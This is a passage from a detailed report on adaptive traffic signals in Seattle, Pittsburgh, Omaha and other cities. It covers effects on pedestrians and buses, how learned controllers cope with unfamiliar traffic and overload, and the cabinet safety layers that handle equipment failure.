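The complaints grew into an argument about whether Seattle should install any more adaptive signals. Ostrow pointed out that SCOOT favoured the direction with the most vehicles, along Mercer, while the busiest bus routes, most cyclists and many pedestrians crossed the street. Events at Seattle Center made this worse, because crowds on foot arrived at the same time as the cars. Ostrow also cited guidance from the National Association of City Transportation Officials, which recommends adaptive control only for suburbs and for event venues where traffic varies a lot. That guidance is hard to apply to Mercer, which runs through a dense neighbourhood and past an event venue.

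A coalition called Move All Seattle Sustainably asked the city to install no more adaptive signals until the technology could "measure and mitigate delays to people walking". The city council partly granted this request in November 2018. Packer (2018) reports in *Transportation Budget Sails Through City Council with Only Minor Tweaks* that the council barred SDOT from going ahead with adaptive systems until the department presented a plan to detect people on foot, on bicycles and in buses, and to fit them better into the signal cycle.

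The condition required a plan but did not require results. A year later SDOT was preparing adaptive signals on Denny Way, a few blocks south of Mercer, before its pilot of pedestrian detection was ready. *The $10 Million Plan for Adaptive Signals on Denny Way* (Packer, 2019) describes people at one crossing there getting about 10 seconds of walk time and then waiting another 70. SDOT expected peak-time waits to stay the same for both pedestrians and drivers, and at some junctions people would have to press a button to cross Denny.

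In January 2021 the city adopted general rules for all its signals. *SDOT Policy for Traffic Signal Cycle Time, and Pedestrian Signal Timing* (Emery, Chang and Rasmussen, 2021) sets a target and a maximum cycle length for each type of street. The last column below gives the average wait at each maximum, calculated from the formula with 7 seconds of walk time.

| Street type | Target cycle | Maximum cycle | Average wait at the maximum |
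|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 50–90 s | 90 s | 38 s |
| Neighbourhood streets in urban villages | 60–100 s | 120 s | 53 s |
| Main streets in urban villages, and urban centre connectors | 60–120 s | 150 s | 68 s |
| Industrial access | 80–160 s | 180 s | 83 s |

Urban villages are the districts with the most shops, restaurants and other places to walk to. Seattle Bike Blog (2020) objected to the draft policy because it allowed cycles of two or even two and a half minutes in some of the city's densest neighbourhoods. The signed policy kept both limits, and staff can exceed them for special events, detours and incidents.

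The policy also gives people longer to cross. It calculates the clearance time for someone walking at 3 feet per second instead of 3.5. The walk and clearance times together must also be long enough for someone who starts 6 feet back from the kerb and walks at 2.5 feet per second. On a 70-foot road, the combined time goes from 27 seconds to about 30.

The third change is pedestrian recall at all signals in urban centres and urban villages, which have about 65 percent of the city's signals. Nearly 480 of Seattle's 1,100 signals already worked this way, according to SDOT's *We've updated our traffic signal policy*. SDOT first proposed recall in fewer places, then expanded the proposal after feedback from an advisory group that included members of the city's pedestrian, bicycle, transit and freight boards. Staff can make exceptions where fewer than 25 pedestrians an hour cross, or where recall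 would delay buses by more than 20 seconds per cycle.

A rough calculation shows why a threshold makes sense. A 90-second cycle repeats 40 times an hour. If 25 people an hour arrive at random, someone will be waiting in only 46 percent of cycles, so more than half of the automatic walk signals serve nobody. Each one still keeps the side road green for at least 22 seconds while main-road traffic waits. With 100 people an hour, someone is there in 92 percent of cycles, and a button or camera could save very little green time. SDOT's 2017 efficiency argument is therefore sound for a quiet crossing but weak for a busy place like South Lake Union.

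Parts of the policy conflict. Longer crossing times can force longer cycles, which make everyone wait longer for the next walk signal. Emery and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that shorter cycles could slow buses and freight, and that recall could delay everyone on a corridor, including pedestrians. They judged that easier and safer crossing was worth these possible delays.

### Recall and detection near the university

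Seattle later tried the other approach, detecting pedestrians without a button, at one junction beside a light-rail station in the University District. Cameras with trained image recognition counted people for five minutes. If the count was high, the adaptive software ran an all-walk phase, with all vehicles stopped, more often during the next five minutes. Even when working properly, this design would respond slowly to a trainload of passengers, because most of them would reach the crossing before the signal timing changed.

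The pedestrian system never worked well enough for SDOT to evaluate it. The signal controller apparently couldn't manage it along with everything else connected to the controller, and often went into flashing mode. In its final report to FHWA, the city nevertheless concludes that pedestrian recall gave "more consistent crossings and fewer public-safety conflicts than dynamic detection".

The first half of that conclusion is true almost by definition, since recall shows a walk signal in every cycle. The report gives no figures for the second half, and it lists conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles among the things the city could not measure. The finding is better read as the engineers' judgement, which is sensible because recall needs no camera and works on an ordinary controller. It is little evidence of how people would fare with working pedestrian detection.

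SDOT's *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements* (2025) says the pilot influenced a policy that now favours recall citywide. That must refer to a later revision of the 2021 policy, because the first accuracy test took place more than two years after it, in July 2023.

The city also cited recall as its reason for not measuring pedestrian delay in its test of adaptive software on 15th Avenue NE. The plan had been to use changes in the timing of the pedestrian phase to check that the delay stayed the same. By the time of the test, every signal in the area was on recall, and SDOT concluded that it could not measure the effect "in any meaningful way".

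But recall guarantees only that the walk signal appears in each cycle, however long the cycle is. If the adaptive software stretched a cycle from 90 seconds to 110, the average wait with a 7-second walk would rise from 38 seconds to 48. SDOT's monitoring system recorded cycle times, so the city could have made a reasonable estimate of pedestrians' waits from those and the walk times. The estimate would have been less exact than filming people at the kerb, but much better than leaving pedestrians out.

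### Pittsburgh's complaints and fixes

Surtrac drew similar complaints in Pittsburgh. Mobility Lab's *In Pittsburgh, machine learning improves traffic for all road users* (2018) reports that early in the deployment pedestrians felt stranded at signals optimised for cars. Near Bakery Square, a development on Penn Avenue, pedestrians found the timing between the walk lights and the traffic signals confusing, and the city had to adjust it, according to *CMU, Pittsburgh's Surtrac program aims to ease traffic congestion* (Daniels, 2015). In The Pitt News' *Traffic signals get smart*, one critic expected that having to press a button and wait would encourage people to jaywalk.

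The cause was much the same as on Mercer. The cameras pointed at vehicles, so the software scheduled vehicles. Nick Ross, Pittsburgh's chief traffic engineer, told Popular Science that the first system "was very good at moving cars" but had some of the known flaws of adaptive systems, many of which favour one way of travelling over others. The magazine's article, *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*, adds that cyclists as well as pedestrians noticed longer waits.

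Surtrac 2.0 coordinates the walk signals with the software's timing. Since Surtrac already plans when each green will end, the walk symbol can in principle stay on until the clearance has to start. Based on preliminary analysis at selected junctions, Carnegie Mellon University forecast that this would increase walk time by 20 to 70 percent, depending on how much the timing at each junction varied. At a junction with a 90-second cycle and 7 seconds of walk time, a 70 percent increase would cut the average wait only from 38 seconds to 34. The gain would be larger at junctions that already had longer walk times.

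By 2022, most of Pittsburgh's signals used pedestrian recall, according to the City of Pittsburgh's *SPC Traffic Ops and Safety Meeting* (2022). The city was also testing cameras that could cancel a walk request if the person walked away, or allow more time if someone was still in the crosswalk.

The Surtrac team also built PedPal, a phone app for people with disabilities. It sends the signal a crossing request and the time the user needs to cross, so the user doesn't have to find a button. Someone who walks at 2 feet per second takes 35 seconds to cross a 70-foot road, 15 seconds more than the usual clearance time. Adding 15 seconds to every 90-second cycle would take up 10 minutes of each hour. With the app, the signal adds the time only when a user requests it. A request for a later phase is certain to get the extra time in the next crossing cycle, but one that arrives during the current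 phase may come too late.

Smith, Rubinstein and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting Pedestrians with Disabilities to Adaptive Signal Control for Safe Intersection Crossing*, tested the app with 14 people on real crossings in Pittsburgh. On a five-point scale, participants gave it 4.5 for its likely effect on safety and 4.4 for efficiency, though these are opinions about a prototype, collected by its developers. The features participants liked are more telling, since twelve mentioned the countdown of the time left to cross and only three mentioned the extra crossing time. Blind participants crossed faster without the app. The researchers thought they were rushing because they were unsure how much time they had left.

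Blind pedestrians often judge when to cross by listening to the traffic and learning how long each phase lasts. Participants said this is harder at quiet junctions and where the green changes length from cycle to cycle. Adaptive controllers vary the green by design, so they can make a crossing harder to use even for a blind person whose average wait has not changed. An app or an audible signal can help, but the app works only for people who carry a suitable phone and know how to use it.

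### Buses, bicycles and side streets

Bus passengers can gain or lose when a signal adapts. A bus that runs along the main road benefits from the same green as the cars around it, while a bus that crosses the main road waits with the pedestrians. On 15th Avenue NE, southbound buses between 5 and 9 in the morning took 124 seconds to cover about a third of a mile with the adaptive software on and 84 seconds with it off. If such a bus carries 40 people, they lose 1,600 person-seconds in total. About 87 cars would each have to save 15 seconds, as southbound cars did in the morning peak, to offset that loss.

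That comparison doesn't prove the software slowed the buses, since time at stops also varies, and afternoon buses were faster in both directions. But the project's benefit-cost ratio left out bus passengers, so slower buses wouldn't have changed it.

If a detector misses a cyclist on a side street, the light may stay red until a car arrives, and some cyclists will give up and ride through it. SDOT tried four camera arrangements in the University District, and the last one detected 97 percent of cyclists in its final test. A detected cyclist will eventually get a green, but how soon depends on the timing rule, and the test did not measure how long cyclists waited. Karen Lightman, who headed a Carnegie Mellon institute that works with Pittsburgh, told Mobility Lab that Surtrac could hold a green for two more seconds when a cyclist approaches at 20 mph, which is enough time for someone about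 60 feet away to reach the junction.

Side-street drivers often benefit from the same signal settings as pedestrians, since both need the main road to stop. At a 70-foot crossing, pedestrian recall guarantees side-street drivers a green of about 22 seconds, even when the software has detected only one car. A green of that length might have helped the drivers who queued on Kirby Avenue in Champaign.

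### Which neighbourhoods get the equipment

Funding has partly determined where adaptive signals go. On Denny Way, the company renovating the Seattle Center arena was to pay about $2 million of the $9.8 million cost as a condition of its project, with the rest coming from the city, the port and a regional grant. Packer describes the aim as getting event traffic to the highway quickly. In Pittsburgh, the hospital group UPMC and several local foundations gave about $1.3 million for the pilot, and governments gave about $500,000. The sites Daniels lists are all in or near the fast-growing East End. Only about 8 percent of the city's roughly 600 signals were due to be adaptive by mid-2015.

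Adaptive signals have also gone into districts that weren't rich. Surtrac began in East Liberty, which Smith and colleagues describe as a historically underprivileged and largely African-American neighbourhood into which technology companies and young professionals had recently moved. The choice of location doesn't show whether longer-standing residents benefited. A household without a car saves no driving time, though it may gain from faster buses and cleaner air, and its members still have to cross the street.

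Neither Pittsburgh's timed drives nor Seattle's test on 15th Avenue NE separated the results by income or race. Drivers passing through a neighbourhood may have gained while residents waited longer, and the published averages would not show it. In the field test of PedPal, 12 of the 14 participants were white, and the researchers called the group's ethnic diversity "extremely low".

### How far better sensors and rewards would help

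Developers reasonably reply that the early systems neglected pedestrians because they couldn't detect them and didn't count them, and that engineers can fix both faults. Smith told Popular Science that Surtrac's scheduling model applies to both pedestrians and vehicles. In a learned controller, the designer can simply add pedestrians to the reward.

Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a simulation of a 750-metre campus road in Charlotte, North Carolina. One policy controlled the signals at a junction and at seven crossings between junctions. The real crossings have no signals, and drivers there have to yield to people on foot. For each signal, the reward multiplied the number of vehicles waiting by the longest wait among them, did the same for pedestrians, and applied a penalty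 that grew exponentially. Normal demand was about 2,200 pedestrians and 200 vehicles an hour. The average waits, in seconds, were:

| | Fixed-time signals | Learned policy | No signals at the seven crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, normal demand | 5.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Vehicles, normal demand | 31.3 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| Pedestrians, double demand | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Vehicles, double demand | 42.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 |

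Pedestrians waited up to 67 percent less than under fixed-time control, and drivers up to 52 percent less. So shortening one group's wait does not have to lengthen the other's, at least when the old timing is poor. The fixed plan here was poor because it gave each direction 90 seconds of green at a junction on a road with about 200 vehicles an hour. Compared with the road as it is now, the policy saved neither group any time at normal demand. Its advantage there is safety, because signals separate people from cars. Without signals, conflicts in the simulation rose from about 2 at half the normal demand to 28 at two and a half times.

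Some of the saving might disappear on a real street. The fixed plan gave pedestrians 16 seconds at each of the seven crossings, following US guidance. The policy chose a new action every 10 seconds, and the only timing rule that Poudel and colleagues describe for it is a 4-second yellow before each red. The policy could end a crossing phase too soon for someone who had just stepped off the kerb. A mask that blocked such early changes would prevent this, but pedestrians and drivers would then wait longer.

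The policy also received an accurate count of everyone within a few metres of each signal. Seattle spent years trying to get such a count from cameras at one junction. At high demand, queues from one signal sometimes spread back to the previous signal.

Even with better sensors, someone has to decide how much each person's wait should count. In this reward, one waiting vehicle at the junction counts as much as 1.25 pedestrians who have waited equally long. At the other crossings, where traffic comes from two directions, one pedestrian counts as much as 1.6 vehicles. The researchers chose the scaling constants behind these weights by experiment. A bus with 40 people on board counts the same as a car with one. A city could choose other numbers, but few residents would think to look for such choices in a formula.

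The learned policy also changed the lights more than five times as often as the fixed plan. These frequent changes kept the waits short, and the reward included no penalty for them. A road with such frequent changes could be harder to cross for the blind pedestrians in Pittsburgh who time their crossings by ear, even if the average wait were short.

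## What happens when traffic is unlike what the controller was built for?

Adaptive signals can help most in unusual traffic when some roads still have spare capacity. On overloaded roads in Los Angeles and Omaha, controllers with engineered rules made poor decisions, and Omaha switched its system off in the evening peak. There is almost no record of learned controllers operating on real streets in such conditions. In simulation, a policy trained on one traffic pattern did worse than actuated control on some movements when the pattern changed a lot, while a policy trained on three patterns mostly maintained its performance.

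Traffic can be unusual in at least three ways. Volume may exceed what the junction can carry, as on a diversion route. The total may be normal but split differently between turns. When a bridge closes, for example, a left turn that usually gets 60 cars an hour might get 400. Or an event may change what good control means, as in an evacuation, when getting people out matters more than reducing average delay. Traffic leaving a stadium can be unusual in all three ways at once.

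### When the queue outgrows the street

Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour arrive on a two-lane approach whose green time lets 900 through. The queue grows by 300 vehicles an hour, so after half an hour 150 are waiting. With 75 vehicles in each lane, each taking up 7 metres, the queue is 525 metres long, and the last driver to join it will wait 10 minutes. If arrivals then drop to 700 an hour, the queue takes another 45 minutes to clear.

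City junctions are often much closer together than 525 metres. In Pittsburgh's East Liberty, where the signals average 382 feet (116 metres) apart, this queue would reach the previous junction in less than seven minutes. Cars stopped inside that junction would then block the cross street, holding up drivers who never meant to use the overloaded road. Their queue could block a third junction, and if the queues link up all the way around a city block, nobody in the loop can move.

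A controller that uses only the queues on its own approaches can contribute to gridlock. Suppose 30 cars are waiting at a junction on the main road and 12 on the side road. Beyond the junction, the main road already holds 28 cars and is almost full, while the street that the side road leads into holds one. If the longer queue gets the green, its drivers either can't move or have to stop in the middle of the junction. Back-pressure control subtracts the queue ahead from the queue waiting. The main road scores 2 and the side road scores 11, so the side road goes first.

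In *Simple abstract models to study stability of urban networks*, Gupta, Patil and Vu (2023) compared the two approaches in theoretical models and found that controllers with both upstream and downstream information were better at avoiding gridlock that can't clear on its own. Monitoring downstream traffic requires extra detectors or communication links between junctions. The 30 cars still have to wait, but they do so where they block fewer people.

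Minimising delay can start a queue even at a single junction. FHWA's *Signal Timing Under Saturated Conditions* gives the example of two crossing streets, one carrying 1,000 cars an hour in each direction and the other carrying 1,000 one way and 100 the other. A green on the first street serves nearly twice as many cars, so minimising delay gives that street close to two-thirds of the cycle. The busy approach on the second street carries as much traffic as either approach on the first, but it gets only about a third of the cycle and may become congested.

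When a road is overloaded, engineers usually change the objective. They try to get as many vehicles as possible through the bottleneck and to keep queues where there is room for them, even if side streets no longer clear every cycle. A policy trained to cut total delay keeps that objective unless its designers add a way to change it.

### What detectors register under a standing queue

A detector can count only the vehicles that pass over it. At the overloaded junction, a loop at the stop line counts 900 vehicles an hour no matter how many are waiting behind it. *What Is an Effective Way to Measure Arterial Demand* (Cetin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) explains that sensors can't measure demand in a long overload, because the queue grows past them and the flow at any point can't exceed the road's capacity. A controller that calculates green times from counts would therefore underestimate demand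 at this junction by a quarter.

If the street ahead is full, cars can't move on green and the loop detector counts almost none, just as it would on an empty road. Occupancy helps tell the two apart, because a stopped car keeps the loop occupied. But a loop under a queue of 525 metres is no more occupied than one under a queue of 100 metres. A learned controller with cameras also can't tell how long a queue is once it extends beyond their view.

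Demand can be estimated from how fast the back of the queue moves. In the example, it moves away from the junction at about 1,050 metres an hour. Over two lanes, that is roughly 300 extra vehicles an hour. Adding the 900 getting through gives the true demand of 1,200. Cetin and colleagues estimated demand from the speeds of vehicles that report their positions, which show when congestion reaches each end of a stretch of road. Their two methods came within 4 percent of field counts. They designed the methods for planning road projects, so a signal controller would need a faster version.

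### Overloaded roads in Los Angeles and Omaha

Campbell and Skabardonis (2014), in *Field Testing the Effectiveness of Adaptive Traffic Control for Arterial Signal Management*, found several of these faults in the field. At nine signals along five miles of the Pacific Coast Highway in Los Angeles, they compared the city's adaptive system, which uses engineered rules, with newly optimised fixed plans. When the road was overloaded, the adaptive system gave too little green to the critical approach at the bottleneck and more than necessary at the signals before it. Beyond the bottleneck, badly chosen offsets delayed the cars that had just got through, and could have made them queue back into it.

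Despite its mistakes, the adaptive system beat the fixed plans for through traffic in the peak direction, and the two did about equally well at midday.

In Omaha, Nebraska, a commercial adaptive system slowed westbound evening traffic on Dodge Street, the city's busiest corridor. The city installed the system at nine junctions there and 22 on 84th Street in 2019, and the supplier adjusted it in early 2020. *Evaluating ASCT Operations for Dodge Street Corridor* (Sharma, Poddar and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the old timing plan, which the city restored for a week in February 2020. Between 5 and 6 pm, the average westbound journey on Dodge Street took 5.1 minutes under the old plan and 8.5 minutes under the adaptive system. The city then turned off adaptive control there during the evening peak.

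Sharma and colleagues suggest that the system couldn't handle overload. One possible reason is that it ran shorter cycles than the old plan in the evening peak, though it ran longer ones at most other times. Shorter cycles reduced delay on the side streets, but they also lose a larger share of their time. With 10 seconds lost per cycle, a 150-second cycle loses 7 percent of its time and a 90-second cycle loses 11 percent. When a road is already full, losing a few percent of capacity can keep the queue from clearing.

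Omaha's system also lengthened journeys at most quieter times of day, so overload doesn't explain all of its results. The evening peak on Dodge Street was by far the worst case, but the system didn't fail in every busy period. On 84th Street, southbound journeys in the evening peak got 15 percent shorter.

### When the turns change

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, by Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, tests a learned controller on traffic that travels in different directions from the traffic it was trained on. The junction is imaginary, but its signals follow the standard American layout of eight phases, with separate phases for through traffic and left turns from each of the four directions. The policy picks one of eight pairs of phases that can safely run together, and a mask enforces minimum green and clearance times. The reward is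 minus the total delay of the vehicles at the junction.

The researchers trained one policy only on traffic pattern A and another on patterns A, B and C. They tested both on patterns that were in neither training set, and compared them with actuated control that they had optimised separately for each test pattern.

On pattern A, both policies beat actuated control on every movement, cutting average delay by 11 to 32 percent. The table shows what happened as the traffic became less like pattern A, measured by an index that is 0 for identical patterns.

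| Test pattern | Difference from A | Trained on A only | Trained on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.22 | Beat actuated control on most movements | About the same |
| F | 0.46 | Less consistent | Better than the other policy on the busier movements |
| D | 0.60 | Worse than actuated control for eastbound through traffic and left turns | Beat actuated control on most movements |

The policy trained on three patterns did almost as well on pattern A as the other policy, though it needed about 1,250 simulated hours to stabilize, compared with fewer than 500. The largest gap was on the southbound left turn, where its saving over actuated control was 23 percent, compared with 30 percent for the other policy.

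On pattern D, northbound and southbound vehicles turning left still waited slightly longer under the broader policy than under actuated control. Each of those turns carried only 60 vehicles an hour. Kwesiga and colleagues attribute the longer waits to the reward, which counts only total delay, and training on more patterns doesn't change the reward.

It is also unclear how far the robustness extends. Pattern D differs from A by 0.60 but from B by only 0.35, so the policy that had trained on B had trained on traffic closer to D. Every unfamiliar pattern in the published tests was within 0.35 of at least one pattern in that policy's training. The experiment is good evidence for training on a wide range of traffic, but weak evidence that such a policy can handle traffic outside that range.

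The baseline also had an advantage, because engineers had tuned the actuated signals for pattern D in advance, which a city can't do for a sudden bridge closure. Real signals would still be running settings made for pattern A. The policy trained only on A might have beaten those settings, but nobody tested this.

Kwesiga and colleagues also kept traffic between 50 and 105 percent of capacity. Below that range, minimum green times largely determine the signal timing, and well above it, maximum green times do. The results therefore cover changes in turning traffic but not serious overload. They also assume perfect vehicle counts and come from a simulation whose driver behavior the team did not calibrate against a real street.

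### The 2020 lockdowns

The pandemic changed traffic in many places at once. Intertraffic's *Rethinking traffic management after COVID-19* reports that Glasgow's roads ran at 25 percent of capacity in April and May 2020. *Impact of COVID-19 on Traffic Signal Systems* (2021) describes more walking and cycling in some parts of US cities, a change that a controller would have missed if it only scaled down its usual pattern of car traffic.

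Omaha's adaptive system ran through the lockdown and shortened its cycles as traffic fell. In *Adaptive Signal Control Implemented in Nebraska Provided Adjustments During Atypical Conditions* (2023), the U.S. Department of Transportation treats this as a success, and cites shorter journeys alongside it. But journeys get shorter under almost any control when most of the traffic disappears. The average times on Dodge Street, in minutes, show how little the software may have contributed:

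| | Old plan, normal traffic | Adaptive, normal traffic | Adaptive, strict lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.90 |
| Westbound | 4.80 | 5.72 | 4.92 |

During the lockdown, the adaptive system only matched the old plan's performance on ordinary days in February. Nobody ran the old plan then, but on emptier roads it would probably have done at least as well as it had in February.

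The system's weakness was probably coordination between signals. Sharma and colleagues found that, at most times of day, groups of vehicles arrived at the signals at worse moments than before, even during the lockdown. City staff likewise thought the system chose cycles and splits well but struggled to keep traffic moving from one signal to the next, and they found its offsets hard to understand. The system had responded to the change in demand, but drivers gained little from its response.

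Only the Manchester trial ran learned controllers on real streets during the lockdowns, and accounts of it do not give separate results for those weeks.

### Roadworks in West Allis

West Allis, a suburb of Milwaukee, installed adaptive signals because it expected unusual traffic. Wisconsin is rebuilding 3.5 miles of Interstate 94, with closures due to continue through 2028, and many drivers are likely to divert to West Greenfield Avenue. The state provided about $770,000 for a system from the company NoTraffic at 12 junctions. The system uses cameras and radar, and the city calls it AI-based, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the timing rule came from training.

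In a September 2026 press release, the City of West Allis reported that average delay fell from 23.6 seconds per vehicle to 17.6, or about 25 percent. On Greenfield Avenue itself, delay fell by 26.7 percent in the morning peak and 14.5 percent in the afternoon peak. A city engineer added that people noticed the improvement even though the roadworks had increased traffic. If traffic did increase, the 25 percent may understate the effect of the signal change.

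The city measured its own project, and the release gives no dates for the measurements, no traffic volumes and no separate figures for days with closures. It also doesn't give the age of the previous timing plans, so simply retiming the signals for the diversion might have achieved part of the gain. But the works will pass through several stages over the next two years, and each could need new timing plans. That makes West Allis a stronger case for adaptive control than a corridor with stable traffic.

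The release gives benefits of $25.5 million over five years and a benefit-cost ratio of 71 to 1, but $25.5 million is only 33 times the $770,000 cost. A ratio of 71 implies a cost of about $360,000, so the calculation must leave out some of the spending or count it differently.

### Events, storms and evacuations

Evaluations of adaptive systems before 2000 found an average delay reduction of 19 percent during special events, according to the review by Sharma and colleagues. The same evaluations found reductions of 7 to 42 percent in normal traffic, so they don't suggest that adaptive control helps most during events.

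Newer tests often exclude unusual days. Seattle's test area, beside the University of Washington, includes a 72,500-seat stadium and two movable bridges, and motorways run along two of its sides. The city's final report to FHWA describes frequent surges of traffic there, but its predictions of less delay and more reliable journeys explicitly excluded major events and incidents on those motorways. In Omaha, the timed drives on 84th Street took place in fair weather and avoided holidays.

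Excluding days with unusual traffic is reasonable in a short test, because one football match could affect traffic more than the software does. But cities often buy adaptive control to handle those days. For example, Seattle Transit Blog expected the new system on Mercer Street in Seattle to hold eastbound greens far longer when a late concert ended at the arena. The early results the city released covered ordinary travel times, not concerts.

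Storms also change how much time drivers need to stop or clear the intersection. On the 70-foot road described earlier, side-road traffic needs 5.2 seconds of yellow and red clearance. If snow halves the braking rate and drivers slow to 20 mph, the same formula gives about 7 seconds. A policy that only chooses phases can't add the extra time, so an engineer has to change the setting. Snow can also cause an overload without any extra traffic. If queues drain 20 percent more slowly, an approach that can normally carry 900 vehicles an hour can carry only 720.

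A policy trained to cut total delay has the wrong reward for an evacuation. It counts a car leaving the danger zone the same as one crossing town on an errand, so it would stop the outbound road whenever enough cross traffic built up. None of the tests in Omaha, Seattle or Los Angeles covered an evacuation, so the case for using adaptive signals during one rests on reasoning and simulation.

### Does adaptive control do best when demand fluctuates?

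Supporters of adaptive control argue that a fixed plan suits only the traffic its engineers expected, so software that responds to live traffic should improve on it most when demand varies. Critics answer that the software fails when conditions go beyond its range. Both claims fit the evidence once we account for spare capacity.

Martin, Perrin and colleagues (2003), in *Adaptive Signal Control II*, connected the real SCOOT software to simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and compared it with up-to-date optimised signal plans. At 90 percent of capacity, SCOOT reduced delay by up to 21 percent in a street network and 13 percent on a corridor, but the improvements were small at and above capacity. Gayah, Gao and Nagle (2014), in *On the impacts of locally adaptive signal control on urban network stability*, similarly found that adaptive signals helped at moderate levels of congestion. When every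 approach is full, extra green time for one has to come from another that also needs it.

Blocked roads gave SCOOT more opportunity to reduce delay. In simulations by Martin and colleagues, it cut delay by 7 to 25 percent during incidents of 15 to 45 minutes, with larger reductions in longer incidents. An incident overloads some approaches while others may have green time to spare. Actuated signals can make matters worse, because a growing side-street queue keeps extending its green to the maximum while the main road needs that time to clear. SCOOT can hold traffic back before the blockage and clear the queue beyond it.

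How quickly demand changes also matters. Sharma and colleagues cite research on isolated junctions in which adaptive control performed best when demand changed slowly, but second best when it changed rapidly. That is plausible for systems such as SCOOT, which adjust signal timing a few seconds at a time. A learned policy can react faster, but it may react badly to traffic unlike any it was trained on.

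### Limits, event plans and fallbacks

The simplest defence is to limit what the controller can do. Maximum green times are especially important in an overload, because both learned and actuated controllers repeatedly reach them. If the main road's maximum is 50 seconds and the side road's is 30, an overloaded junction will divide its green time about 5 to 3, however the policy was trained. Engineers should therefore choose these limits with the worst hour of traffic in mind.

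Engineers can prepare a plan in advance for a scheduled event such as a match or concert. A good plan has separate timings for when queues build up, peak and clear. Staff may still take over on the day. This approach doesn't work for unexpected disruptions, such as a burst water main.

Another defence is gating, or perimeter control, in which signals at the edge of a crowded area keep too many cars from entering at once. In simulations by Keyvan-Ekbatani, Gao and colleagues (2016), combining gating with adaptive signals considerably reduced delay. The adaptive signals let the streets inside carry more traffic, and gating kept them working well for longer. However, the queues move to the edge, so the people who live there need to be part of the decision.

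A city can also try to detect unfamiliar traffic and switch to a simpler method. Some central systems already compare live detector data with past records and flag anything abnormal. For a learned controller, engineers could measure how far today's turns differ from those in training, with an index like the one Kwesiga and colleagues used. In their experiment, a difference of 0.22 did little harm and 0.60 did a lot, so an alarm could be set between those values. The right threshold would vary by junction, and the index would be least reliable in an overload, when detectors undercount the busiest movements. The alarm also needs a delay, because a junction that switches back and forth between two methods loses time at every change.

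Switching to a fixed plan helps only if the plan suits current traffic. JCT Consultancy, a British traffic signal firm, notes that engineers can take a site off SCOOT and run fixed plans, but must update those plans regularly as traffic changes. They can also return the junction to local actuated control, which still responds to the vehicles present. Omaha could switch off its adaptive system in the evening peak because it had a well-timed plan to go back to. A city that buys adaptive control to avoid retiming its signals may, after five years, have only an outdated plan to fall back on.

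## What happens when sensors, links or the controller fail?

An adaptive signal needs a fallback for broken equipment as well as for unfamiliar traffic. Safety equipment in the roadside cabinet prevents conflicting movements from getting a green light at the same time, whatever the adaptive software commands. It doesn't correct bad timing, so queues can grow for miles after a sensor or data link fails, even if the signal meets every safety rule. Nearly all the evidence on such faults comes from controllers with engineered rules, but learned controllers depend on the same cabinets and links, and often on more sensors.

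### How the safety layers work

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the 70-foot main road from the earlier examples. The walk symbol lit up 12 seconds ago, and the adaptive software now requests a green for the main road. Three layers decide what happens to the lights:

1. The adaptive software proposes the change. It may run in the cabinet, at a control centre or in the cloud.
2. The signal controller applies the minimum green and clearance times. It holds the side-road green for about another 10 seconds, then runs 5.2 seconds of yellow and red clearance, which gives the pedestrian time to finish crossing.
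3. The conflict monitor measures the voltages that reach the lights. If two conflicting greens are on at once, it puts the whole junction into flash.

Action masking can keep a learned policy from making illegal requests, but the controller and the monitor still do their own checks. The monitor measures the lights' power supply directly, so it can catch a wiring fault as well as a software error.

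The monitor can also respond when the controller freezes. *Conflict Monitor Harness Tester*, a wiring list from Missouri's transport department, includes connections for the red, yellow and walk signals, for supply voltages and for a "watch dog". A watchdog is a timer that the controller has to keep resetting. If the controller's software freezes, the timer runs out and the junction switches to flashing signals.

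Flashing operation has to work without the equipment that failed. Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires a separate flasher that keeps running even if a technician removes both the controller and the monitor. All the greens go dark except arrows for movements that never have to stop. The main road may have a flashing yellow, which lets drivers continue with caution, while side-road drivers have a flashing red and must stop. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red on every approach after a malfunction, so that everyone stops. The junction keeps flashing until a technician repairs it, according to Jefferson County's *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic at a signalized*, a page of answers for residents.

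Monitors can break too, so agencies test them. WSDOT, Washington State's transport department, has a test for the monitor that comes with each new cabinet. The City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) covers roadside checks, including checks for conflicting signals and for red lights that fail to come on. A police officer directs traffic while the technician works.

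These layers do not catch many problems. The software can legally give the main road its maximum green and the side road its minimum in every cycle. It can show pedestrians the shortest permitted walk signal after a two-minute wait. It can also send cars towards a street that is already full, because the monitor checks which lights are on, not whether traffic can move. Jefferson County adds that a crash or strong wind can turn a signal head so that drivers on the wrong road see its green. The monitor would not react because the voltages would still be correct.

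### Richardson's plug-in agents

Richardson, Texas, relied on these layers when it let researchers from the University of Texas at Dallas control three junctions on Waterview Parkway. In their system, DALI, a software agent for each junction estimates the delay under several timing plans and picks the one with the least delay. Before it relieves a congested phase, the agent exchanges messages with other agents to check whether the extra traffic would cause problems further on. Reinforcement learning sets only three thresholds, which determine what counts as congestion and how many junctions take part in the decision. Engineers wrote the rest, so DALI is an adaptive controller with a small learned component.

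The city ruled out new equipment, so the agents had to work with ordinary loop detectors, which were few and were missing from some residential roads. The agents also had to communicate over the city's wireless network and work with internet-ready controllers from different manufacturers. They had to be as safe as commercial systems and easy for the researchers to monitor and update.

Getting permission took two years. Traffic engineers checked the algorithms, and the researchers built a simulation of the city's whole signal network for the transport director to review. The researchers presented simulated results to the city manager, then connected real controllers and live data to the simulation and presented the new results to the city council.

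The agents requested greens from the signal controllers, which switched the lights. The researchers set the controllers to actuated control and gave each one a set of virtual detectors. To request a green, an agent marked one virtual detector as occupied and the others as empty. The controller then served the corresponding phase by its ordinary rules, including the minimum green and clearance times.

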